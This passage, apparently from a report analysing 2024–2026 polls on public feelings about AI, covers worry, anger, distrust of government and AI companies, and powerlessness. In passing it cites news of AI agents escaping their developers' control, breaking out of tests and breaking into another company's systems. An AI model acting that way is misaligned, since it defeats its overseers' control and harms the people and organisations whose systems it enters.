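| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm than good, or more good than harm, in day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |
| Verasight, June | Agree or disagree, separately, with feeling "anxious" and with being "excited" | 61% anxious | Not offered | 48% excited |

When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, and the positive side seems to lose the most. Pew and Quinnipiac found nearly the same negative share, but Quinnipiac's positive share was almost four times as large. If the two questions measured the same thing, most of Pew's middle group would lean towards optimism when they had to choose. This comparison is only a rough guide because the questions differ. A person can be concerned about the spread of AI and still expect it to be useful at home.

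A middle answer can also hide changes in opinion. Someone who is mildly in favour of AI one year and mildly against it the next might tell Pew "equally concerned and excited" both times, but switch sides in Quinnipiac's poll. This may partly explain why Quinnipiac recorded an 11-point rise in pessimism while Pew's figure for concern rose by only 2 points.

The format of the question affects the results as much as the middle option does. Verasight asked people whether they agreed with a statement about being excited by the possibilities of AI, and 48% did. YouGov gave people a list of ten feelings about advances in AI and asked them to select all that applied, and 16% chose "excited". People choosing from a list leave out feelings that they would admit to if someone suggested them. The same thing happens with negative feelings. On YouGov's list, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but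 only 23% chose "scared", the same share as "hopeful".

Verasight's two percentages add up to 109%, so at least 9% of Americans must be both anxious and excited. Many agreed only mildly, with 21% strongly agreeing that they felt anxious and 12% that they were excited. Strong feelings are mostly negative in other polls too. In an October survey of 2,545 adults that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", as Roser reports.

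Wording also affects the totals. "Anxious" is a stronger word than "concerned", and people are more easily hopeful than excited. This could explain why Navigator Research found less negative feeling than Pew and three times as much positive feeling. The wording also suggests that the pollsters' politics did not make the public look gloomier than it is, although it might have had a different effect in a poll on another subject.

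Finally, people are more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In one YouGov survey, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected them in their own lives, while 31% expected positive effects in each case.

### Countries where excitement is more common

Pew put its concerned-or-excited question to people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, by telephone in 13 of them and mostly face to face in the others. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that the United States and Italy had the highest concern. These are the results for some of the countries:

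| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |

Only Israel and South Korea had more people who leaned towards excitement than towards concern. Those who leaned towards excitement were still a minority in both countries. South Korea's figure for concern was low largely because six in ten people there felt both excitement and concern.

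India's figure is also low because about a quarter of Indians didn't answer (the three answers add up to 74%). India and Kenya were the only two countries where fewer than half of adults had heard or read even a little about AI. Some of the calm in poorer countries may therefore come from unfamiliarity with AI, and it might not last. According to Stanford HAI, the share of Indians who told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country, while excitement rose by 2 points.

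Asia looks far more enthusiastic about AI in Ipsos's 2025 results than in Pew's. China and Indonesia were the most excited of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, and fewer than half of people in each were nervous. But in Pew's survey the same year, only 14% of Indonesians were more excited than concerned. The two results are compatible because Ipsos asks about each feeling separately. An Indonesian who is very excited and slightly worried will agree that AI products are exciting, but may still tell Pew that she feels both.

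Ipsos (2026) again found large regional differences. In the Asia-Pacific countries 64% of people were excited and 52% nervous, so at least 16% were both. In North America 29% were excited and 65% nervous. In Europe 39% were excited, a smaller share than in Asia or Latin America, but only half were nervous.

The British are more nervous about AI than other Europeans. Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 62% are nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries in the 2026 survey, and 29% are excited. A British poll from 2023 found far less nervousness, but it offered a range of feelings to choose from, so the two results don't show that nervousness has doubled.

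### Who is more anxious

Navigator Research found that American men were almost evenly split, with 34% more anxious about AI and 35% more hopeful, while women were more than twice as likely to be anxious (45%) as hopeful (21%). Among women with a college degree, 51% were more anxious and 19% more hopeful. Being a parent doesn't explain the difference between the sexes, because fathers were more hopeful than anxious and mothers were the reverse. The gap between the political parties was about as large, with 46% of Democrats more anxious, compared with 34% of Republicans.

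A similar gap between men and women exists in Britain. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 30% of men and 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity, and 44% of women disagreed. The gap also appeared among university students, who were more positive overall.

The largest differences in Navigator Research's results were between people who use AI a lot and people who don't. Among frequent users, 26% were more anxious and 40% more hopeful. Among people who rarely or never use it, 58% were more anxious and only 11% more hopeful.

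A national survey led by researchers at Rutgers University found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all adults (Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*). Frequent users may have just as many worries as other people but more hopes, which could explain why Navigator Research's results differ. Navigator asked which feeling was stronger, so extra hope would move someone out of the "more anxious" group even if their worry stayed the same. It is also unclear whether using AI reduces anxiety, because people who are frightened of AI have a reason to avoid it.

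People who worry about money or the economy tend to be more anxious about AI. Among Americans who were uneasy about their own finances or thought the economy was doing badly, 49% were more anxious about AI and 23% more hopeful. Among people who were confident about either, 29% were more anxious and 44% more hopeful. AI may be adding to these people's economic worries, or they may be worried about most things. The more anxious groups also overlap. A woman who rarely uses AI and is uneasy about her finances belongs to three of them, and separate percentages can't show which of the three matters most.

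### What people are afraid of

Researchers at Chapman University in California have asked Americans about their fears since 2014, using a long list of possible harms. For the 2026 edition, NORC at the University of Chicago questioned 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the survey. It reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, the third most common fear, and 49.7% feared that AI would hurt the economy, the seventh. Fear of corrupt government officials came first, at 61.1%, and fear of another world war second, at 58%.

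Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered Americans' top ten fears for the first time, and that more Americans feared its effects on politics and the economy than feared climate change. But the margin of error is 3.79 points, so the order of the fears from third to tenth is uncertain, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* explains.

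The new ranking also does not prove that fear of AI has grown. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) had already asked about AI replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2% feared. Several news reports wrongly said that Chapman's researchers had never asked about AI before the new survey. Almost the same share feared for the economy a year later, and that fear ranked seventh. By then, the researchers had added questions about other harms from AI, and fewer fears ranked above those harms. Fear of corrupt officials, for example, fell by 8 points in a year. The top fear about AI also concerns politics, and some people who report it may be expressing a low opinion of politicians.

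The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain between 16 and 29 April 2026 for two King's College London institutes, one for AI and one for policy. Four in ten (41%) agreed that they were afraid of AI, and 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. Between a quarter and a third neither agreed nor disagreed with statements like these. Even so, 43% thought they would use AI in future, while 26% thought they wouldn't.

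The most alarming American figure comes from Quinnipiac's September poll, which followed a series of warnings about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% in the headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

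Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading if "a risk" means any chance at all. The words "could potentially" cover even very unlikely outcomes, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still be very concerned about it. The question doesn't measure how likely people think the disaster is, how often they think about it or whether it frightens them. The 38% is a better guide to the depth of feeling, because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give a telephone interviewer.

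In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Under appraisal theory, people who mainly fear misuse should be angrier than people who mainly fear AI acting on its own, because they have someone to blame.

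### The rise in anger

Few pollsters ask about anger, although psychologists expect it to have different effects from fear. The best evidence comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, the project behind the Rutgers survey. Its researchers asked 4,767 Americans in late 2024 and 5,154 between 5 July and 1 August 2026 how they felt about AI. The share who said they were angry rose from 19% to 30%.

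Chance can't account for the change, since with samples of this size the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.7 points before weighting. The bigger doubt is whether the participants represent the public, because they opted in. PureSpectrum, a market research company, recruited them using quotas for age, gender, race and region, and the researchers then weighted the answers to match the population, including its internet use. Roser left all opt-in polls out of his comparison. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

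Careless or insincere answers of this kind inflate the share of any unusual response, so the true level of anger could well be below 30%. They would explain the 11-point rise only if they had become much more common in less than two years, so the rise is better evidence than the 30% itself. Settling the question would still take a probability sample.

The rise in anger is more striking because Pew found almost no change in concern over roughly the same period. Americans may be about as worried as they were in 2024 but quicker to blame someone. If so, the theories predict more protests, letters and donations than the level of worry alone would suggest. But the Monitor's result doesn't show whom or what people are angry with. It might be a company that replaced its staff, the makers of fake videos, Congress, or AI itself, and the target may determine whether their anger affects politics.

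The totals also don't show how many angry people are worried. With half of adults worried and 30% angry, it could be anywhere from none to all of them. YouGov's list of ten feelings, from "cautious" to "indifferent", leaves out "angry", and Pew and Navigator Research didn't offer it as an answer either. A pollster with a probability sample could test the increase by adding "angry" to the answers, then asking people who chose it whom they were angry with.

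## Whether people think governments do too little, and whom they distrust

The research that recorded rising anger about AI did not identify whom people were angry with. The government is a likely target, because most Americans think it is doing too little about AI and most doubt that it could regulate AI well. A person can hold either belief without the other.

### Too little regulation

Two American pollsters have asked about government regulation of AI more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI. The table gives the share who answered "too little" or "not enough".

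| | Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Annenberg, June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 83% | 88% | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 67% | 80% | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 57% | 59% | 53% | 58% |

A majority of every group gave this answer every time, including Republicans, even though their party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout.

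Quinnipiac's totals are higher partly because its question offers no middle answer. In March 2026, only 13% told Quinnipiac that the government was doing enough, half the share who told Annenberg that it had done about the right amount. Quinnipiac's question also has no option for people who think the government regulates too much.

Whether the belief is spreading is less clear. Quinnipiac's total rose by 5 points in a year. Its margin of error is 3.3 points for 2026 and 2.5 for 2025, but only the 2026 figure accounts for weighting. If weighting widened the 2025 margin in the same proportion, the margin on the change is about 4.5 points, which the rise only just exceeds. Independents moved the most, by 13 points.

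Annenberg has better evidence on change because it questioned mostly the same people twice. Of the 1,320 adults it questioned between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 had also answered in the spring. The total rose by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.2), and by 3.4 points (−0.3 to 7.1) among those who answered both times. The second interval is narrower because following the same people removes chance differences between samples, but both intervals include zero. The interviews ended just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the results can't show whether that news changed anyone's mind.

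The Annenberg Public Policy Center first reported 72% for independents in its summary of the spring survey. That figure was based on 115 people, which implies a margin of error of about 11 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026, tables). In August the centre reissued the results and counted as independents people who had not named a party, which increased the group to 162 people and lowered the share to 61%. The figures for the two parties stayed the same, so the safest reading is that independents fall somewhere between the parties or close to the Democrats.

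Neither pollster specified which government it meant. When Annenberg asked who should lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Most people with an opinion were therefore probably judging the federal government, including those in states that have passed their own AI laws.

### Will and competence

A government can fall short because its officials lack the will to act or the competence to do it well. Ruth, the invented legal secretary, might think that senators care more about AI companies than about her job. Or she might think that they mean well but couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

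Under appraisal theory, she should feel angry if she doubts the senators' will to act, and mostly worried if she doubts their competence. New senators might resolve the first doubt, but resolving the second would take engineers, inspectors and a budget.

Pollsters seldom ask about the two doubts separately, so the wording of each question is the best guide to what respondents had in mind. Five polls from 2026 show the range of wording. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) covers 1,005 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file in January. YouGov polled 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the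 Associated Press and NORC. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October.

| Poll | What the pollster asked | Doubt that the question captures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Mostly competence | 67% had not too much or none |
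| Fox News | Confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly | Competence | 63% lacked it |
| CNA (Reuters/Ipsos) | Whether the Trump administration and Congress take the risks of AI seriously enough | Will | 57% said the administration did not, 54% said Congress did not |
| CBS News (YouGov) | Whether government policy will make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways | Either | 67% said it will not |
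| Labow (AP-NORC) | Approval of how President Trump is handling AI | Either, mixed with opinions of Trump | 31% approved |

The share who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll was also 67%, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The three identical figures are a coincidence. Someone who thinks federal agencies can regulate AI, but that Trump won't let them, could have expressed confidence to Pew and still given negative answers to CBS News and AP-NORC.

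Only the Reuters/Ipsos question is clearly about willingness to act, since taking a risk seriously requires no expertise. About a third of Republican voters said that the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all. The Fox News question is the most clearly about competence, because it mentions ability. Pew's question is about regulating "effectively", which suggests competence, but someone who expects the government not to try will also have no confidence in the result. CBS News asked for a prediction, and people can predict failure for any reason.

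The polls also measured how firmly people hold these doubts. In Pew Research Center's (2026) detailed results, the share with "not too much" confidence was 41% in both August 2024 and February 2026, while the share with none rose from 21% to 26%. Overall doubt therefore rose from 62% to 67% entirely because more people had no confidence. In the CBS News poll, 47% thought the government "probably" would not ensure appropriate use, and 20% said it "certainly" would not.

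Some people blame the lack of will on the influence of AI companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. The finding comes from a July poll in closely contested congressional districts, so it may not hold for the whole country. Hiring more government experts will not reassure people who think AI companies have too much influence, because the experts would answer to the same politicians.

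### The president and the parties

Trump's low rating on AI has not given the Democrats much of an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, 39% trusted neither and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten thought neither was.

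Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on interviews from 1 to 5 October, found a similar result. A majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans on the issue, and many were unsure or trusted neither party. AP-NORC finished interviewing on 28 September, the day before Trump signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, while Navigator Research and Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people after it. The accord evidently did not persuade most voters that the administration took the risks seriously. It may have persuaded a few, but Reuters/Ipsos has no earlier answers to the same question for comparison.

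In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy, which were 75 or 76 points. About 22% of each party said she would have done about the same on AI, twice the share who said so about the economy. Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, thinks either party could still win people over on AI. But 65 points is still a very large gap, and AI looks unpolarised only when compared with issues on which almost everyone sides with their party.

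### AI companies

Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies at least as much as they doubt the government. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none, and 3% had a lot. Pew's February figure was lower, with 59% having little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew's question covered every company that uses AI, which could include a respondent's own employer, and it was asked before the summer's news about AI agents that broke out of tests. The two polls can't show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

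The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of adults in an online Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The poll surveyed 1,277 adults and ended on 20 September. The question is similar to the one about governments doing too little, but it is about companies. The result doesn't show whether people think the companies are careless or the problem is too hard for them.

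Other answers suggest that most people doubt the companies' motives more than their skill. CBS News asked, yes or no, whether AI companies were pursuing each of four aims by encouraging people to use AI. In response, 78% said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they wanted to make tasks easier. Most people seem to think the companies are capable and have several aims, some of which would harm the public.

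Fewer people now say they don't know enough to judge whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that this share fell from 54% in April 2025 to 46% in March 2026, while the share who said their interests were not represented rose from 37% to 47%. The share who felt represented stayed at 5%. Many people who formed an opinion during that year apparently formed a negative one, although Quinnipiac surveyed different people each time. The share who thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI hardly changed, at 73% and then 76%.

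### Who should regulate AI instead

Navigator Research reported on 21 October that when it asked whom people would trust to regulate AI, the most common answer was independent experts from outside both the government and the AI industry. One would expect this answer from people who distrust both politicians and companies. But experts can't make binding rules unless a legislature gives them the power, and "independent" doesn't specify who would appoint and pay them. It is also unclear whether a government testing body staffed by scientists would count as independent.

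The answer also depends on the options offered. An earlier Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee AI, without listing independent experts among the main choices. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Most voters chose government oversight over industry self-regulation, but the industry came first because that 61% was split among three answers.

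Many people want the government to act even though they expect it to do badly. Navigator Research's August report found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. Most people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Aghion and colleagues' model predicts that people who distrust companies will want government action even if they expect the government to do badly.

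### Trust in other countries' governments

Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than people in many other countries do. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India, 22% in Greece and 44% in the United States, where 47% did not trust their country to do so. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026, which uses Ipsos's figures, puts the United States last among the countries surveyed, with 31% trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly.

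These differences don't match what governments had done. Greeks were less trusting than Indians, although the European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in the world, covers Greece, and India has no general law on AI. Greeks may not know about the act, or may think that their own officials will enforce it badly. Indians, many of whom know little about AI, may be expressing trust in their government as a whole.

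### Inaction or general distrust

People might distrust the government on AI because it has not acted on AI, in which case new AI laws should raise confidence. Or they might distrust it on everything and give the same answer when a pollster mentions AI. Confidence should then depend on who is in power and how people feel about government in general, regardless of AI policy.

The best American evidence for general distrust is the way the two parties changed places. These are the shares with little or no confidence in Pew's surveys, counting independents who lean towards a party with that party:

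| | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Government: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

A simple model separates the effect of party from what the two groups have in common. Suppose that a change of president moves each party's doubts about the government by *s* points in opposite directions, and that shared reasons, such as frustration with inaction, move both parties' doubts by *c* points. Then *c* − *s* = −9 for Republicans and *c* + *s* = 20 for Democrats, so the party effect (*s* = 14.5) is more than twice the shared effect (*c* = 5.5). For companies, the same calculation gives an *s* of 6.5 and a *c* of −0.5, so the parties moved apart but there was no shared loss of confidence.

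In this comparison, government inaction can explain at most the shared rise of 5.5 points, and possibly less. The model assumes that Democrats react to a Republican president as strongly as Republicans react to a Democratic one. If Democrats reacted more strongly to Trump, part of the 5.5 points is partisan too. Trust in government as a whole may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. The result for companies does rule out the explanation that Americans lost confidence in every institution involved in AI.

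By March 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI, the reverse of 2024. Trump had been in office for only about two months, which is little time to judge his record on AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a Pew survey from that month in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. The question was worded differently in 2024, so only the order of the parties is comparable.

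Fox News found a similar pattern. The only large groups with a majority confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI were supporters of Trump's movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%). Very conservative Americans usually oppose federal regulation, so they were probably expressing confidence in the people in charge. Overall confidence had stayed much the same since 2023, although the policy had changed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

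The first explanation may still be partly right. Democrats may have lost confidence because Trump revoked Biden's order and opposed state AI laws, so their 20-point change could be a reaction to AI policy as well as to a Republican president. The timing counts against policy as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out as a partial one.

Republicans provide the best evidence that the belief in inaction is about AI in particular, because party loyalty can't explain why they would criticise their own side. In both of Annenberg's surveys, most of them said the government had done too little, although they liked the president and had become more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

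A poll for Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked people whether they worried more that the government would regulate too much or too little, first for AI and then for business in general. On AI, 68% worried more about too little regulation, including 62% of Republicans. On business in general, people split almost evenly, 45% to 44%, with Republicans mostly worried about too much regulation and Democrats mostly about too little. Only 25% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of business, 37 points lower than for AI. The group had just asked people whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, which may have made them more worried about weak rules, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

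The two beliefs probably have different sources. The belief that the government has done too little is largely about AI and crosses party lines, though Democrats hold it more often. Confidence in the government's ability depends much more on general attitudes and especially on which party holds the presidency. Reading the 67% in Pew's survey as a judgment of AI policy therefore overstates what it shows, while the 65% in Annenberg's is closer to such a judgment.

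A single poll answer can reflect both frustration with AI policy and distrust of politicians in general. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, complained that Trump was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She also told the Associated Press that anyone in Washington "is weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves right now", and she wouldn't trust the Democrats either until she saw them do something.

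Pollsters could separate the explanations most cheaply by asking the same people how much confidence they have in the government to regulate AI, medicines and air travel. If most of those who doubt it on AI also doubt it on medicines, which the government has regulated for over a century, inaction on AI can't be the main reason. If many people trust it on medicines but not on AI, the difference measures what they think about AI policy itself. Pollsters should also ask separately whether the government wants to control AI and whether it could.

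Annenberg questions the same panel repeatedly, so it could add a question on general trust in government and see which belief changes first. If people who distrusted the government in the spring were more likely to start saying "too little" by the summer, general distrust is probably shaping their view of AI policy. If people started saying "too little" before they lost trust, the influence probably runs the other way. In either case, something else could be causing both beliefs.

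Two events in January 2027 will allow further tests. New York's law on frontier AI takes effect, so researchers can compare New Yorkers' confidence in their state government on AI with the confidence people in a neighbouring state without such a law have in theirs. The new Democratic majorities in Congress also take their seats that month. If Democrats' confidence in the federal government recovers in the following weeks, before Congress has passed anything on AI, their earlier lack of confidence was mostly a reaction to who was in charge.

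## Evidence that people feel powerless over AI

People who doubt that the government will deal with AI feel powerless if they also think that they can't look after themselves and that voters can't push politicians to act. Pollsters ask about powerlessness much less often than about worry or distrust, and their questions about it cover three separate claims that news reports tend to merge.

People who feel powerless over AI may believe any of three things. The first is that they can't control AI in their own lives. An employee, for instance, can't stop her employer from using software that drafts contracts. The second is that the public can't influence AI policy, which someone might believe if she thinks her senator would ignore ten thousand letters as easily as hers. The third is that AI itself may become uncontrollable, so that even its developers couldn't stop it.

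Ruth could believe any of these without the other two, and different things would change her mind about each. A right to refuse AI at work would give her more control over her own life but no more say over policy. A responsive senator wouldn't reassure her about AI itself if she thinks engineers don't know how to control it.

### Control over AI in one's own life

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted on 9–15 June 2025 with a margin of error of 1.6 points. When asked how much control they had over whether AI plays a part in their lives, 57% answered "not too much" or "none", 30% answered "some", and 13% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit".

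Pew also asked whether people wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. 61% did, 17% were comfortable with the amount they had and 21% weren't sure. In 2024, the shares were 55%, 19% and 26%. If the 2024 survey was about as precise as this one, chance could move these figures by about 2.3 points, so the rise in the share wanting more control is probably real. Most of the rise seems to come from people who had been unsure.

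The 57% who say they lack control are partly describing their circumstances. Almost nobody can keep AI out of a bank's fraud checks or an employer's hiring software, and a person can say so without being upset. The published totals don't show how many people both lack control and want more. Because 57% lack control and 61% want more, which adds up to 118%, the overlap must be between 18% and 57% of adults.

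People can want more control over AI and still be willing to use it. In the same survey, 73% said they would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, but only 13% would let it help a lot.

Differences between groups suggest that lack of control and worry are separate things:

| Group | More concerned than excited about AI | Little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives |
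|---|---|---|
| Men | 45% | 57% |
| Women | 55% | 57% |
| White adults | 52% | 63% |
| Black adults | 51% | 45% |
| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 62% |
| High school or less | 54% | 54% |
| Republicans and leaners | 50% | 58% |
| Democrats and leaners | 51% | 56% |

Women were more concerned about AI than men but no more likely to say they lacked control. Black and white Americans were equally concerned, yet white Americans were much more likely to say they lacked control. People with postgraduate degrees were less concerned than people who had not gone beyond high school, but more of them said they had little control. This may be because they come across AI more often and so notice more uses that they didn't choose. In the survey, 46% of them said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of the less educated group.

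These are comparisons between groups. Within each group, the people who feel they lack control could still be the most worried, but Pew's published tables don't show whether they are.

Pew came closest to measuring self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability, by asking about a specific skill. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person made a picture, video or text. But 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell, and only 12% were extremely or very confident. This question is a clearer measure than the one about control because respondents all have the same task in mind.

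### Influence over AI policy

No survey seems to include a direct question about whether people think the public can influence AI policy. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on powerlessness, because feeling unable to influence policy is the kind of powerlessness most closely tied to the belief that the government is doing too little.

The closest British result is that half of the public don't feel that decisions about AI represent their views and values, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worked with the Alan Turing Institute to survey 3,513 people. The fieldwork took place in November 2024 and used a probability sample, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* But feeling unrepresented is different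 from feeling unable to influence a decision, since someone who dislikes current AI policy might still be confident that voters will change it.

Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that many of the more than 2,000 British adults in another survey wanted the public to have more say in decisions about AI in public services. This suggests they think the public has too little influence, though not that it has none. The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked Americans whether the people leading AI development represent their interests, but that question is mainly about companies.

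Other questions cover power over the government without mentioning AI. In YouGov's *Power of Groups* (2026), a May survey of 2,170 adult US citizens, 9% said that people like them had a lot of power in the United States, 23% said they had some, and 41% said "not much power", the most common answer. Participants in an experiment on official uses of AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tended to agree that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect their lives, but the statement leaves those forces unspecified.

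If most Americans think people like them have little power over anything the government does, many would probably say the same about AI policy. To measure how much of this powerlessness is specific to AI, a pollster could ask half of a sample how much influence people like them have on the government's decisions about AI, ask the other half the same question about taxes, and compare the answers.

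People may be partly right to feel powerless. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public about AI. It examines who took part, whether the governments tried to reach a broad range of people, and whether they showed that they had used the responses. It concludes that policymakers are not really listening to people's concerns. Someone who took part in such a consultation and heard nothing back would have good reason to feel powerless.

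### Control over AI itself

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 US adults, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. That wording covers mass unemployment and a flood of fake videos as well as AI systems that escape their makers. In the same poll, 77% were concerned that US rivals could use AI to cause political chaos, so many respondents may have been thinking of what people would do with AI.

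*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a post by a researcher for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, reports a poll that made voters choose between two worries about AI. More chose economic disruption than AI falling out of human control.

There is little sign that most Americans have given up on regulating AI, though expecting it to become uncontrollable could lead people to do so. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. Few would have reason to say so if they thought it was impossible. This evidence is weak, however, because it is easy to call a goal important. About as many people said the same about protecting workers.

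### Powerlessness and suspicion of AI

Researchers have rarely asked people directly whether AI makes them feel powerless. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, though it is mainly about conspiracy beliefs. In the first of its four studies, 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, answered questions about AI and themselves.

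Three of the questions measured powerlessness, with items such as "because of AI, do you feel powerless?" Two others measured lack of control by asking whether AI made important areas of life, such as work or family, feel impossible to influence. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The researchers also measured how much people felt that AI threatened them or society, and how much they agreed with ten conspiracy statements, some blaming governments and companies and others blaming AI itself.

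| Scale | Number of questions | Average (1–7) | Correlation with conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | 3 | 1.98 | 0.53 |
| Lack of control | 2 | 1.99 | 0.54 |
| Threat to oneself | 3 | 1.89 | 0.59 |
| Threat to society | 3 | 2.82 | 0.63 |

Most participants felt little or no powerlessness. The mean score was 1.98 on a scale that starts at 1, so at most a third of them can have averaged 4, the midpoint, or higher. Pew's finding that 57% reported having little or no control need not contradict this, because Pew asked how much control people had, while Zhao and colleagues asked how AI made them feel. The opt-in sample may also be more at ease with AI than the public is.

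The powerlessness scale doesn't separate powerlessness from fear very well. It correlated more strongly with threat to oneself (0.73) than with lack of control (0.64), the scale it should resemble most. People who feel threatened by AI may say "yes" to any question about whether it makes them feel bad.

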